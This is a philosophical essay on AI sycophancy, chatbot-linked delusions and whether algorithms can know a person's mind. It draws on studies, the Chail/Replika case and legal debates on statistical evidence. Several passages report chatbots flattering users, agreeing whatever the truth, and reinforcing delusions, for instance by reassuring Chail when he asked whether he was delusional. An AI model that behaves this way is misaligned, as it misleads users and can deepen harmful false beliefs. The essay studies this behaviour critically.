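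Sycophantic advice doesn't always push people further towards what they already believe. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 people AI advice across 30 kinds of decision. The advice was measurably sycophantic, but on average it moved people away from their initial leanings, contrary to what most of the experts they surveyed had predicted. One possible reason is that people already know the arguments for their own side. If a chatbot gives a man three points in favour that he has already thought of and one point against that he hasn't, only the point against is new to him.

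It is unclear how much newer models have improved. Cheng's team tested models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, which newer ones have since replaced. Rathje's later experiments used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, but the researchers instructed them to be sycophantic, so the results show how agreement affects people, not how often these models agree unprompted. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) opens with Gemini 3 Pro calling the idea for the paper "strong, timely, and high-impact". The praise may have been deserved, but the paper adds that chatbots tend to agree whether someone asks if films are getting longer or shorter.

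### Delusions that grow in conversation

In most of these experiments, people were a little too sure of an ordinary belief. Some chatbot users have become convinced of plainly false things, such as that they have a special mission or that a conscious being is speaking to them through the app. Journalists and some doctors call this "AI psychosis", although it isn't an established diagnosis.

Dohnány and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*, compare this pattern to a rare condition in which two people share a delusion and strengthen it in each other. They describe a feedback loop in which a user voices a suspicion, the chatbot agrees and elaborates, and the user becomes more confident and states a bolder version, which the chatbot can then agree with too. They call this "bidirectional belief amplification", though they say that a chatbot may only be playing the role of someone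 with beliefs. Their simulation illustrates the loop, but it can't show how often people fall into one.

Osler's *Hallucinating with AI* explains such cases through distributed cognition. Osler argues that someone who routinely thinks, remembers and tells her story with a chatbot can come to hallucinate *with* it, rather than just receive the false statements that people often call its hallucinations. The chatbot may introduce an error, or it may sustain and elaborate a delusion the user already had, as Osler thinks happened with Chail. Osler thinks a chatbot is especially seductive because it works both as a tool for thinking, like a notebook, and as something like another person, whose agreement seems to make a belief part of a shared reality.

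This describes well how such beliefs can develop, since neither Chail's messages nor Sarai's make sense alone. It is harder to show that the delusion itself was spread over Chail and the app. Police arrested him on 25 December, and he was then in custody or hospital, presumably without Replika. He still reported Sarai's presence in early February, so by then his delusion evidently no longer depended on the app. The presence disappeared only after he began antipsychotic medication in March. The simpler explanation is that the app had helped to shape a delusion that was his all along, although a defender of Osler's account could say that the delusion was spread over both in December and had since come to exist only in his mind.

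Real conversations provide more direct evidence than simulations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines the chat logs of 19 people who said that using chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Logs like these can show what a chatbot wrote at each stage, which people may misremember. But a study of only people who reported harm can't show how common the harm is.

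Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (2026), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, instead used an AI system to sort 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Claude. It looked for potential to distort a user's beliefs about reality, for instance by confirming her belief that people were persecuting her or that she had a grandiose identity. It found severe potential for this in about one conversation in 1,300. About one in 2,100 had severe potential to distort a user's value judgments, for example by telling her what to think of her partner's character. Milder cases were much more common, at roughly one in 50 to one in 70.

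These rates are per conversation, not per person. Someone who talks to Claude ten times a week has about 520 conversations a year. If the severe cases of distorted belief fell at random, about a third of such users would have at least one in a year (1 − (1 − 1/1300)⁵²⁰). If a few people had most of the cases, far fewer users would be affected, but those few would have them repeatedly. The second pattern is more worrying for delusions, because the loop depends on repetition.

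The study judged the *potential* for distortion from the text of conversations and did not check what users came to believe. Conversations with this potential became more common over time. The increase may reflect changes in who uses Claude and for what, so it doesn't prove that newer models were worse, but it also gives no evidence that the problem was already going away. Users tended to rate the risky conversations more highly, which is a problem if developers use such ratings in training.

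### Causing a delusion and keeping one going

To show that chatbots cause delusions, researchers would need evidence that some people who became delusional would have stayed well without a chatbot. News reports can't provide that evidence. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users and one person in 5,000 develops psychosis each year for other reasons. Then 20,000 users will become psychotic each year even if the chatbot has no effect, and many of them will have talked to it about their delusions because they already talk to it about other parts of their lives.

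Cause and effect may also run the other way. Someone who is becoming psychotic may sleep less, withdraw from friends and spend whole nights talking to a chatbot, so heavy use could be an early symptom. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) notes that many of the people in reported cases already had mental health conditions. That makes it less likely that chatbots alone caused their illness, but chatbots may still have contributed, since a vulnerable person might have stayed well without them. A study that compared rates of new psychosis in similar people who do and don't use chatbots heavily, and recorded whether the heavy use or the symptoms came first, would provide much better evidence.

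The evidence that chatbots sustain delusions is stronger, though still incomplete. Chat logs can show a person expressing doubt and a chatbot dispelling it, as when Chail asked if he was delusional. Tests such as *DelusionEval* (2026) can measure delusion-linked behaviour in chatbots. Neither logs nor tests can show how long the belief would have lasted without the chatbot's reassurance. Delusions are hard to shift, and Chail's might have persisted even if his chatbot had challenged it.

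A chatbot can also affect what a delusion is about without causing the illness. Chail had reported imaginary companions since childhood, and Hilliard thought it reasonably possible that they took a new form as he lost touch with reality. Without Replika he might still have become psychotic, but he wouldn't have planned to join Sarai after death, and that hope was one of his motives.

### Why agreement that the user produced is not evidence

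Most people who ask a chatbot about themselves aren't delusional, but they face a milder version of the same problem. If a man thinks he was right to leave his job and a chatbot agrees, it is natural for him to feel more confident. As with the smooth explanations of Fowler's grades, his added confidence is justified only if the chatbot would have been less likely to agree had he been wrong.

Suppose the chatbot would agree with him 95 percent of the time if he was right and 90 percent of the time if he was wrong. If he first thought he had an even chance of being right, its agreement should raise his estimate to only about 51 percent. If it would agree equally often either way, as with the question about films, its agreement should not change his estimate.

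It might seem that a perfectly honest chatbot would solve the problem. It would help, but it could judge only the account he gave. In the language of probability,

P(he was right | his account and the reply) = P(he was right | his account),

because the reply depends on what happened only through his account of it. Wittgenstein imagined someone buying several copies of the same morning newspaper to make sure that what it said was true. Someone who checks his story against a chatbot that has heard only his story is doing much the same.

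The equation holds only if he has already drawn every conclusion that his account supports, which nobody has. A chatbot might point out that his dates don't add up, or tell him that many people feel relieved for a month after leaving a job and regret it later. He can learn from these replies because they add reasoning or general facts that he lacked, but they can't confirm that his account was complete.

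Repetition makes the mistake worse. Suppose a man thinks his theory about himself has a 10 percent chance of being true. He also thinks there is an 80 percent chance that his chatbot always agrees with him, and a 20 percent chance that it is honest, agreeing with 90 percent of true theories and 10 percent of false ones. He asks ten times, in different ways, and it agrees each time. If he treats each reply as having its own 20 percent chance of being honest, his confidence climbs to about 40 percent. But a chatbot that always agrees would do so all ten times whether or not the theory was true, so the ten agreements are mainly evidence that he has that kind of chatbot. His confidence should rise only to about 11 percent.

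A chatbot can mislead even people who reason well by selecting true statements that fit what they already believe. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a mathematical model in which a perfectly rational user can grow more and more confident in a false belief while talking to a sycophantic chatbot. Rathje and colleagues found that one-sided facts did more than praise to make people's opinions more extreme. In an experiment in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, a chatbot's default behaviour made people more confident but less likely to discover the right answer. People given unbiased evidence discovered it five times as often.

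The woman who quarrelled with her brother could start a new conversation and tell the story from his side, as if she were him. If the chatbot supports "him" as readily as it supported her, she'll know that its support was weak evidence that she was right. If it still responds that he was wrong, that is slightly better evidence, but it is based only on the facts she put into both versions, and her brother could tell her what she left out.

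### Friends who flatter

One could reply that friends do all this too, and people don't generally consider friendship a threat to self-knowledge. Friends hear one side of a quarrel, take that side, and praise the person for being brave.

Flattery works in much the same way whoever it comes from, so a flattering friend may be just as misleading as a flattering chatbot. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, AI wrote all the replies, but some participants thought a person had written the one they read. Those participants trusted the reply more than those who thought it came from AI, but replies that agreed with them swayed both groups' judgment of the dispute about equally.

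The evidence also doesn't show that chatbots flatter people more than their friends do. Cheng and colleagues compared the models with strangers on Reddit and with advice columnists, who have no reason to spare anyone's feelings. A fair test would compare the models with people's friends on the same disputes, and the friends might well have endorsed the litterer too.

However, friends, like Osler's sister, often have evidence of their own. Suppose the woman who quarrelled with her brother has a loyal friend who takes her side 90 percent of the time when she is right and half the time when she is wrong. If she starts with an even chance of being right, the friend's agreement should still raise it to 64 percent, compared with 51 percent for the chatbot in the earlier example. Agreement from a friend who would take her side no matter what gives her no evidence, but people usually learn which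 of their friends are like that.

In *A Talking Cure for Autonomy Traps* (2023), the philosopher Regina Rini points to another difference between a chatbot and a friend. A chatbot can seem to act freely and for its own reasons, but its makers design it to give way to the user. A friend can be hurt, change the subject or refuse to discuss the brother again, so people who want to keep their friends have to give some weight to what those friends think. Few people would call a loyal friend objective, but they seem to find it hard to notice how readily a chatbot gives way. Rathje's participants considered sycophantic chatbots unbiased and disagreeable ones highly biased, and Cheng's often called sycophantic chatbots "objective" or "honest".

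Flattery from a chatbot may also make people less inclined to hear from anyone else. In a study by Ibrahim and colleagues, participants who had one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot felt more strongly than those who used a neutral one that they had talked about their problem enough, a small effect of 0.26 standard deviations. They also expected that making a friend, partner or relative understand would take more effort, another small effect of 0.18. Over three weeks, people with the sycophantic chatbot became slightly less satisfied with their social lives, although they spent no less time with others. If they still see their friends but no longer tell them about their quarrels, their friends have less opportunity to disagree with them.

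Nobody else had that chance in Chail's case. He told his family he was leaving to start training with the Royal Marines, and wrote in his journal that he had been lying to almost everyone except Sarai.

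## An algorithm that says what a person believes or wants

An agreeable chatbot is a poor guide to its user's mind because it would have agreed with almost anything. Philosophers have also considered a highly accurate algorithm that contradicts the person it describes. Suppose a program has read ten years of your messages and is right 95 percent of the time about what people believe, want and intend. Existing profiles are far less accurate. But even if a program never made a mistake, it might be odd to ask it what you think.

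iHub's Dutch research project *Do algorithms know better?* examines how such algorithms challenge the liberal idea that individuals know best what they want. If a program did know better, an employer or a government could overrule what people say and claim to be giving them what they want.

### From unease to a theory of self-knowledge

Casey Doyle, who proposed the presumption in favour of what people say about their own minds, takes up this question in *Listening to algorithms* (2024). The argument has four steps:

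1. There is something out of place about handing an inquiry into one's own mind over to AI.
2. The unease resembles what people feel about algorithms in criminal law. In both cases, a person feels entitled to be treated as an exception to a verdict that rests on a certain kind of evidence.
3. Agentialism, on which people know their beliefs and intentions by making up their minds, can justify that feeling of entitlement.
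4. So there is reason to accept agentialism.

The algorithm is a test case for a conclusion about how people know their own minds. The first step relies on a feeling of unease, which people might have for reasons unrelated to self-knowledge, such as a fear that the company will sell the results. So imagine that the program runs on your own phone and deletes everything afterwards. Over dinner, a friend asks whether you think your father should sell his house. You look at the phone and reply, "There's a 94 percent chance that I think he should." Your friend would be puzzled even if the program was right, because she wanted you to think about your father and the house and be ready to give your reasons.

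### Convicting people on statistics

*Bare statistical evidence and the legitimacy of software-based judicial decisions* (Schmidt, Sesing-Wagenpfeil and Köhl, 2023) explains the legal side of the parallel with two standard examples. In the first, 100 prisoners are exercising in a yard and 99 of them attack a guard. A camera shows one prisoner refusing to join in, but nobody can tell which. Each prisoner is therefore 99 percent likely to be guilty, which is more than the 90 to 95 percent that some people take "beyond reasonable doubt" to mean. Yet convicting a prisoner picked at random would be unjust. In the second example, a taxi hits a woman at night in a town where one company runs 75 percent of the taxis. A civil court usually requires only a probability above one half, but the company's market share isn't enough to hold it liable.

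Philosophers disagree about what statistical evidence lacks. Judith Jarvis Thomson required a causal connection between the evidence and the deed, as when a witness reports a red taxi because she saw one. Enoch and colleagues asked whether the evidence would have been different if the accusation had been false. A company's market share fails this test because it would have been the same even if a rival's taxi had hit the woman.

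Both tests are hard for a jury to use. A mistaken witness fails them, and jurors can't tell whether a witness is mistaken until they know what happened. Schmidt and colleagues therefore prefer a test from Martin Smith, in which jurors consider what would need explaining if the accusation were false. If a video clearly shows a prisoner joining the attack but she is innocent, the video needs an explanation, such as tampering by a guard. If she is just the one prisoner in 100 who refused to join, nothing needs explaining, because one of the 100 had to be innocent.

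Schmidt and colleagues think that programs for predicting crime fail this test. In *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 US case, Eric Loomis received six years in prison after a program called COMPAS rated him as likely to reoffend. Suppose that 80 of every 100 people with his score reoffend. If he were one of the other 20, that would need no explanation. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) argues that every such rule is wrong about some people through no fault of their own, and that everyone it is applied to has a right to be considered as a possible exception, without having to prove that the rule was wrong about them. Whether a decision respects this right depends on how closely it was fitted to the individual, how uncertain it was and how much harm it could do.

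A program that describes your mind might work in the same way. Suppose it infers that you want children because 95 of every 100 people who write messages like yours want them. You could be one of the other five, so you would be right to object if the program presented its inference as certain.

But software can also supply evidence about a particular person. Schmidt and colleagues argue that a program for comparing DNA can sometimes do so, even when the police found the suspect only by searching a database. Similarly, a program might find a resignation letter that you drafted yesterday. If you had no thought of leaving your job, the letter would need explaining. Your claim to be an exception is much weaker against your own letter than against a comparison with strangers. So if you may still resist the program's verdict after it has read the letter, the reason can't only be that such verdicts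 resemble bare statistics.

Another part of the legal debate comes closer to agentialism. Sabera (2025), in *Beyond “Fairness”*, uses Benjamin Eidelson's account of treating someone as an individual, which requires regarding her past choices as her own and recognising that she can still reflect on her inclinations and decide against them. On Sabera's view, punishing people on the basis of a prediction violates the second requirement. Jorgensen, in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, thinks the law may use predictions if people can know in advance which facts count against them and can act to avoid them. Both views leave room for a person's decisions to affect the outcome. Agentialists make a related claim, that what a person believes and intends is partly up to her.

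### A resignation predicted in March

Suppose it is March and another firm has offered you a job. It pays more, but the commute is longer and you would miss two of your colleagues. While you are still deciding, a program predicts that you will resign by September. According to the program, 95 of every 100 employees with a record like yours did.

The prediction could bear on three questions. The first is whether you will leave, and the program may well be right about that. The second is whether you already intend to leave. You haven't decided yet, so if the program reported in March that you intended to go, it would be wrong even if you resigned in May.

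The third question is whether to leave, and the 95 percent figure doesn't help you answer it. The pay is a reason to go and the commute is a reason to stay, but the prediction isn't a reason to do either. If you resigned because of it, you would be leaving for a reason that probably none of the 95 had. They left because of their pay, managers or families, and the prediction depends on the assumption that you would respond to such things too.

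The details behind the prediction might be more useful. If the program relied on the fact that you stopped having lunch with your colleagues in January, you might realise how unhappy you have been, and your unhappiness is a reason to leave. The figure can also help with planning. Your manager might start training a replacement, and you might put off signing a two-year lease near the office. Neither plan settles what you should do about the job.

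A forecast becomes harder to ignore once someone has decided. Suppose a woman resolves to stop smoking, and a program predicts a 90 percent chance that she will start again within a year. She knows what she intends, because she has just resolved to do it, but the forecast is about whether her intention will last. She would be foolish to disregard it, since it gives her a reason to throw away her cigarettes and avoid certain parties. But if she concludes that she is going to smoke, she has stopped trying to quit. Agentialists can therefore accept that people need evidence about what they will do, as long as it doesn't replace resolving.

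Showing people a forecast can also change its accuracy. If ten of the 95 employees who were going to resign stayed because they resented being predictable, the program would be right about only 85 of the 100. If instead the five who were going to stay thought the prediction was settled and left, the program would be right about all 100, without any new information about them. Sabera raises the same concern about criminal risk scores, which may lead people to see themselves as likely offenders.

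### Which facts are up to the person

Andreotta restricts the agentialist claim to "judgement-sensitive" attitudes, which normally change when a person's view of the reasons changes. For example, you stop believing your firm is in trouble when you see healthy accounts. A night's sleep doesn't respond to reasons in this way. The table applies this distinction to statements a program might make.

| Statement | Can you settle it by making up your mind? | What outside evidence can add |
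|---|---|---|
| You intend to leave your job | Yes | Whether the intention is likely to last |
| You believe that your firm will fail | Usually, by judging whether it will | Signs that you act as if you thought otherwise |
| You want another child | Partly | Feelings that you have overlooked |
| You want a cigarette | No | When the craving comes and what sets it off |
| You are disagreeable | No | How you have treated people over the years |
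| You slept for six hours last night | No | Nearly everything |
| You looked at job advertisements on 40 evenings last year | No | A count more reliable than your memory |

Some desires respond to reasons more than others. A wish to move to Lisbon may disappear when you learn what flats cost there, but a craving for a cigarette can survive good arguments against smoking. Sexual attraction isn't a decision either, so the agentialist argument gives no reason to object to the algorithm that Harari imagined on the beach, though there may be other objections, including privacy. The argument also gives people no grounds for rejecting an accurate account of their character or past. Someone who feels entitled to reject her sleep tracker's reading needs evidence that the tracker is wrong.

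Even a belief can be a difficult case. Ralph, the professor in Barz's example, says sincerely that men and women are equally intelligent but treats women as less intelligent. Suppose a program compares his marks on 400 essays with other examiners' marks and finds that he gives women six points less for work of the same standard. If Ralph asks himself whether the sexes are equally intelligent, he will look at the research and conclude again that they are. He has made up his mind about the question, but he still doesn't know that he treats women as less intelligent, which is an important fact about his mind.

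An agentialist could say that Ralph believes in equality but has a habit that conflicts with his belief. Others would say that the marks show what he really believes. Either way, he needed the program, or an honest colleague, to discover the conflict. He can't claim to be an exception to a statistical rule, because the evidence comes from his own marking.

The case also tests Doyle's 2021 rule that others may reject what someone says about her current mental states only if they can explain how she went wrong. A program that displayed only "Ralph believes women are less intelligent: 97 percent" wouldn't provide that explanation. Under Doyle's rule, others therefore couldn't use even a very accurate program to reject what Ralph says he believes if nobody could see how the program worked. Barz would probably take this as another sign that the rule is too generous. Based on the figures alone,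 the university could reasonably ask someone else to mark the essays. Ralph needs an explanation more than the university does, because he can't correct his marking until he knows which essays he misjudged and what he did differently.

### Two kinds of authority

Doyle returned to the subject in the journal *Erkenntnis* with "Might Technology Undermine First-Person Authority?" Ning Fan replied in the same journal in 2025 with "Why AI is not an Epistemic Authority Regarding Our Own Minds", and Doyle answered Fan in "Don't Take their Word for it".

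The truth of Fan's thesis depends partly on what an epistemic authority is. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, borrows a definition from Christoph Jäger. Roughly, a doctor is an epistemic authority for a patient if the doctor is much better placed to know about the illness, is therefore able and willing to help the patient learn about it, and the patient correctly believes this. Authority in this sense is relative to a topic and a time. A program could be an authority on how often you quarrelled with your brother last year without being one on whether you will forgive him. It might also be a better source than you on what you believed in March but be out of date by April.

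Several considerations could support Fan's thesis, but some would no longer apply if programs improved. If the only problem is inaccuracy, more accurate programs could become authorities. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) argue in *Experts or Authorities?* that expertise requires understanding, which AI systems lack, and greater accuracy alone would not answer that objection. They allow that a person who uses such a system skilfully can form a "hybrid" with it, and that the hybrid can be an expert. Ralph and the program together might know more about his marking than either does alone. The agentialist objection would hold even against a program with perfect accuracy and understanding, because while you are still deciding what to do, you have no intention for it to know about.

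First-person authority may be different in kind from epistemic authority, a useful distinction that Doyle draws in the title of a paper in progress, "First-Person Authority is Not Epistemic Authority". A weather forecaster has epistemic authority because she is better placed than most people to know about tomorrow's rain. First-person authority needn't depend on being better placed to know. Someone who tells her colleagues "I'm staying" also commits herself to staying, so they can complain if she leaves the next week. A program's prediction that she will stay doesn't commit her to anything.

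A program could therefore forecast people's actions better than they can without taking over their first-person authority. Its use could still weaken the practice of speaking for oneself. If managers found the forecasts more reliable than conversations, they might stop asking employees about their plans, and employees would have fewer occasions to state them.

### Good evidence, whoever supplies it

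Inferentialists, who hold that people know much of their own minds by inference, can reply to the argument from unease that good evidence about a person is good whoever supplies it. Cassam's Woody inferred that he was fastidious from his urge to tidy his desk, and he could also have used a program's count of how often he tidied it. People already accept this kind of help from one another. When a friend says "you've already decided to go, haven't you?", a person sometimes answers "yes, I suppose I have" and doesn't feel that the friend has overstepped.

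Inferentialists can also explain, without relying on agentialism, why people feel entitled to be exceptions. You have evidence that the program lacks, such as the dread you feel on Sunday evenings or the thought that you can't leave Maria with all the work.

Giving the program the missing evidence could help us choose between the explanations. Suppose a scanner records every feeling and silent thought you have. The inferentialist explanation implies that you would then have no grounds for claiming to be an exception, while the agentialist one implies that you would still have them as long as the decision is open. The agentialist seems to be right here, because a complete record of your thoughts up to noon doesn't contain a conclusion that you will reach at three o'clock, and you can't reach it by reading the record. But if you decided last Tuesday, the scanner recorded that too. You could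 still change your mind, but it would be odd to insist that the scanner was wrong about what you had decided.

This doesn't establish agentialism as a theory of self-knowledge. An inferentialist can agree that deciding differs from predicting, and add that people learn what they have decided by interpreting evidence, such as hearing themselves think "right, I'm going". The difference between deciding and predicting is enough to explain why a forecast can't decide for you, so agentialism isn't the only view that can explain the unease. Step three of Doyle's argument therefore needs further support.

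Some support could come from Andreotta, who argues that knowing one's own mind only by observation would be estranging, and defends this against a reply from Gertler. His argument is persuasive about someone who learned *all* her intentions that way, but less so about someone who occasionally discovers one, like the person whose friend noticed that she had already decided.

### Instrument, testifier or prop

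The conclusions a person may draw from a verdict about her mind also depend on the kind of source it came from. People can learn that they have a fever from a thermometer or a doctor, but they rely on the two in different ways. They check whether the thermometer is accurate, while they can also ask the doctor for reasons and hold her responsible for a careless answer.

A program that estimates stress from the pulse is fairly clearly an instrument. According to the philosopher Ernest Sosa, an instrument is reliable to the extent that it would tend to give correct answers to our questions. To test this for beliefs and intentions, researchers usually compare the instrument's output with what people say or later do. Duede argues that a good track record alone doesn't justify relying on a deep-learning model, the kind of AI behind current chatbots. Engineers can usually explain why a thermometer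 works, which gives people a reason to trust it in a room where nobody has tested it, but nobody can yet give a similar explanation for a chatbot's output about why someone wants to leave her job.

Chatbots also resemble people who tell us things. Bell's 2026 thesis, *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, proposes modelling AI systems as testifiers because they often function like human advisers. However, Koskinen (2023) explains in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* that philosophers of science largely accept that trust, unlike mere reliance, is possible only between accountable agents. If a therapist is careless about Kate's relationship with her mother, Kate can complain to the therapist's professional body. A chatbot may produce an apology, but it has no reputation or licence to lose. Its maker does, and may answer for a faulty product, but nobody at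 the company formed a view about Kate's mother.

In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) rejects the idea that chatbots literally tell people anything. On most philosophical theories of meaning, their sentences are meaningless, because the programs don't intend to communicate and don't follow conventions as speakers do. Mallory thinks users make believe that someone is speaking to them, using the text as a prop. A prop's role doesn't depend on what its producer intended, so an actor can use a banana as a dagger even though the farmer grew it for another purpose.

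Mallory's main example is ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's statements into questions. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, was startled when his secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room while she used it. He saw this as a sign of delusional thinking. Mallory replies that if the secretary had believed the program was a person, she should have worried about switching it off at night. Mallory compares her instead to someone who cries at a play and doesn't want a colleague watching.

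People can still learn facts through make-believe. Someone who knows that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot knows roughly where to find it, although Italy isn't a boot. Similarly, people treat a calculator as though it answered their questions, and they gain knowledge because its outputs reliably match the correct sums. How much anyone can learn from a chatbot depends on how it works and what its developers trained it on. Mallory also accepts that some users aren't pretending and really are deluded about what they are talking to, such as Chail, who believed he would join Sarai after death.

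Majszak and Sartori (2026) argue in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* that AI is a new kind of case that may be both a scientific instrument and an expert. For self-knowledge, it seems best to classify each use of a chatbot separately. A chatbot is working as an instrument when it averages your sleep over a month. If it reports what researchers have found about people who change jobs, you can treat the report much as you would a person's, and check the studies.

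If a chatbot writes "you want to leave", the statement may be most useful for the reaction it provokes. People sometimes toss a coin to settle a hard choice and, when it lands, notice that they are disappointed. Their disappointment is evidence of what they want, even though the coin landed at random. A chatbot's verdict can work in the same way, even if it has no better basis than the coin toss. However, a disappointed person feels free to ignore a coin because nobody thinks it has examined her life. If she thinks the chatbot understands her, she may instead dismiss her disappointment as resistance to the truth.

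A conversation with a friend can involve more than reacting to a verdict. Doyle is writing a handbook chapter called "How Conversation Generates Self-Knowledge and Why Chatbots Can't". If Mallory is right, one obvious difference from a friend is that a chatbot doesn't mean what it says, so it can't really disagree with you. That leaves open whether a person needs real disagreement to learn about herself, or whether a convincing imitation would do.

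### Replacing one's reasons or weighing the verdict among them

If a program did qualify as an epistemic authority on some fact about you, you could respond in either of two ways that Lange compares. Under *preemptionism*, its verdict replaces your own reasons. Under the *total evidence view*, you weigh its verdict together with your own reasons. Lange is writing about expert fields such as medicine, but the comparison also applies to forecasts of a person's own conduct.

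Preemptionism rests on a track-record argument. Suppose that the program is right about whether people will resign 95 percent of the time, that you are right about yourself 70 percent of the time, that your errors are independent of its errors, and that leaving and staying are equally likely to begin with. When the two of you disagree, the chance that the program is right is

(0.95 × 0.30) ÷ (0.95 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70) = 89 percent.

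If you overruled the program whenever you disagreed with it, you would be wrong in most of those cases. Weighing your own forecast wouldn't change which answer you accept, but it should change how confident you are in that answer, to 89 percent when you disagree with the program and 98 percent when you agree. Someone who ignored her own reasons would be 95 percent confident in both cases.

Weighing makes a larger difference when you have information that the program lacks. Suppose that this morning you agreed to lead a two-year project, and that people who stay are 40 times as likely to do this as people who leave. The program's odds of 19 to 1 that you will leave become 19 to 40, or a probability of about 32 percent. If you had let its verdict replace your reasons, you would still expect to leave.

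Lange rejects preemptionism for AI partly because of cases like this. Authorities can miss things, and users who are impressed by a system's record may assume that it has already taken their own reasons into account. Many AI systems also give no reasons that could take the place of the ones a user has abandoned. Lange therefore recommends deferring to a proven authority by default, but reconsidering in any of four situations:

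- The question lies outside the area in which people have tested the system.
- There are signs that it is biased or keeps making the same mistake.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees with it.
- The user has evidence that it probably didn't consider.

Someone who is making up her mind will often be in the last situation, because she may think of a new reason at any moment. The first situation is also common. For example, a program that companies have tested only on resignations has no track record on intentions, so a manager who infers from its forecast that an employee has been planning to leave is using it for something it hasn't been tested on. Lange thinks few current AI systems would easily qualify as authorities in the first place.

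Lange also argues that weighing keeps experts in practice, since a doctor who always defers may lose the skill needed to notice a mistake. A person who regularly asks a program what she wants might likewise get worse at working it out herself, although nobody appears to have tested this. When considering a job, for example, she would get less practice at comparing the salary with the commute, or at noticing that something else bothers her.

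Even the total evidence view is limited, because it is only about what to believe. It covers how much weight to give a forecast when you ask whether you *will* leave your job, but even an accurate forecast carries no weight when you are deciding whether *to* leave. If a chatbot tells you that you seem to have decided already, you can check whether you have, for example by considering whether you have been planning a farewell speech. If you haven't decided, you still have to weigh the pay against the commute.
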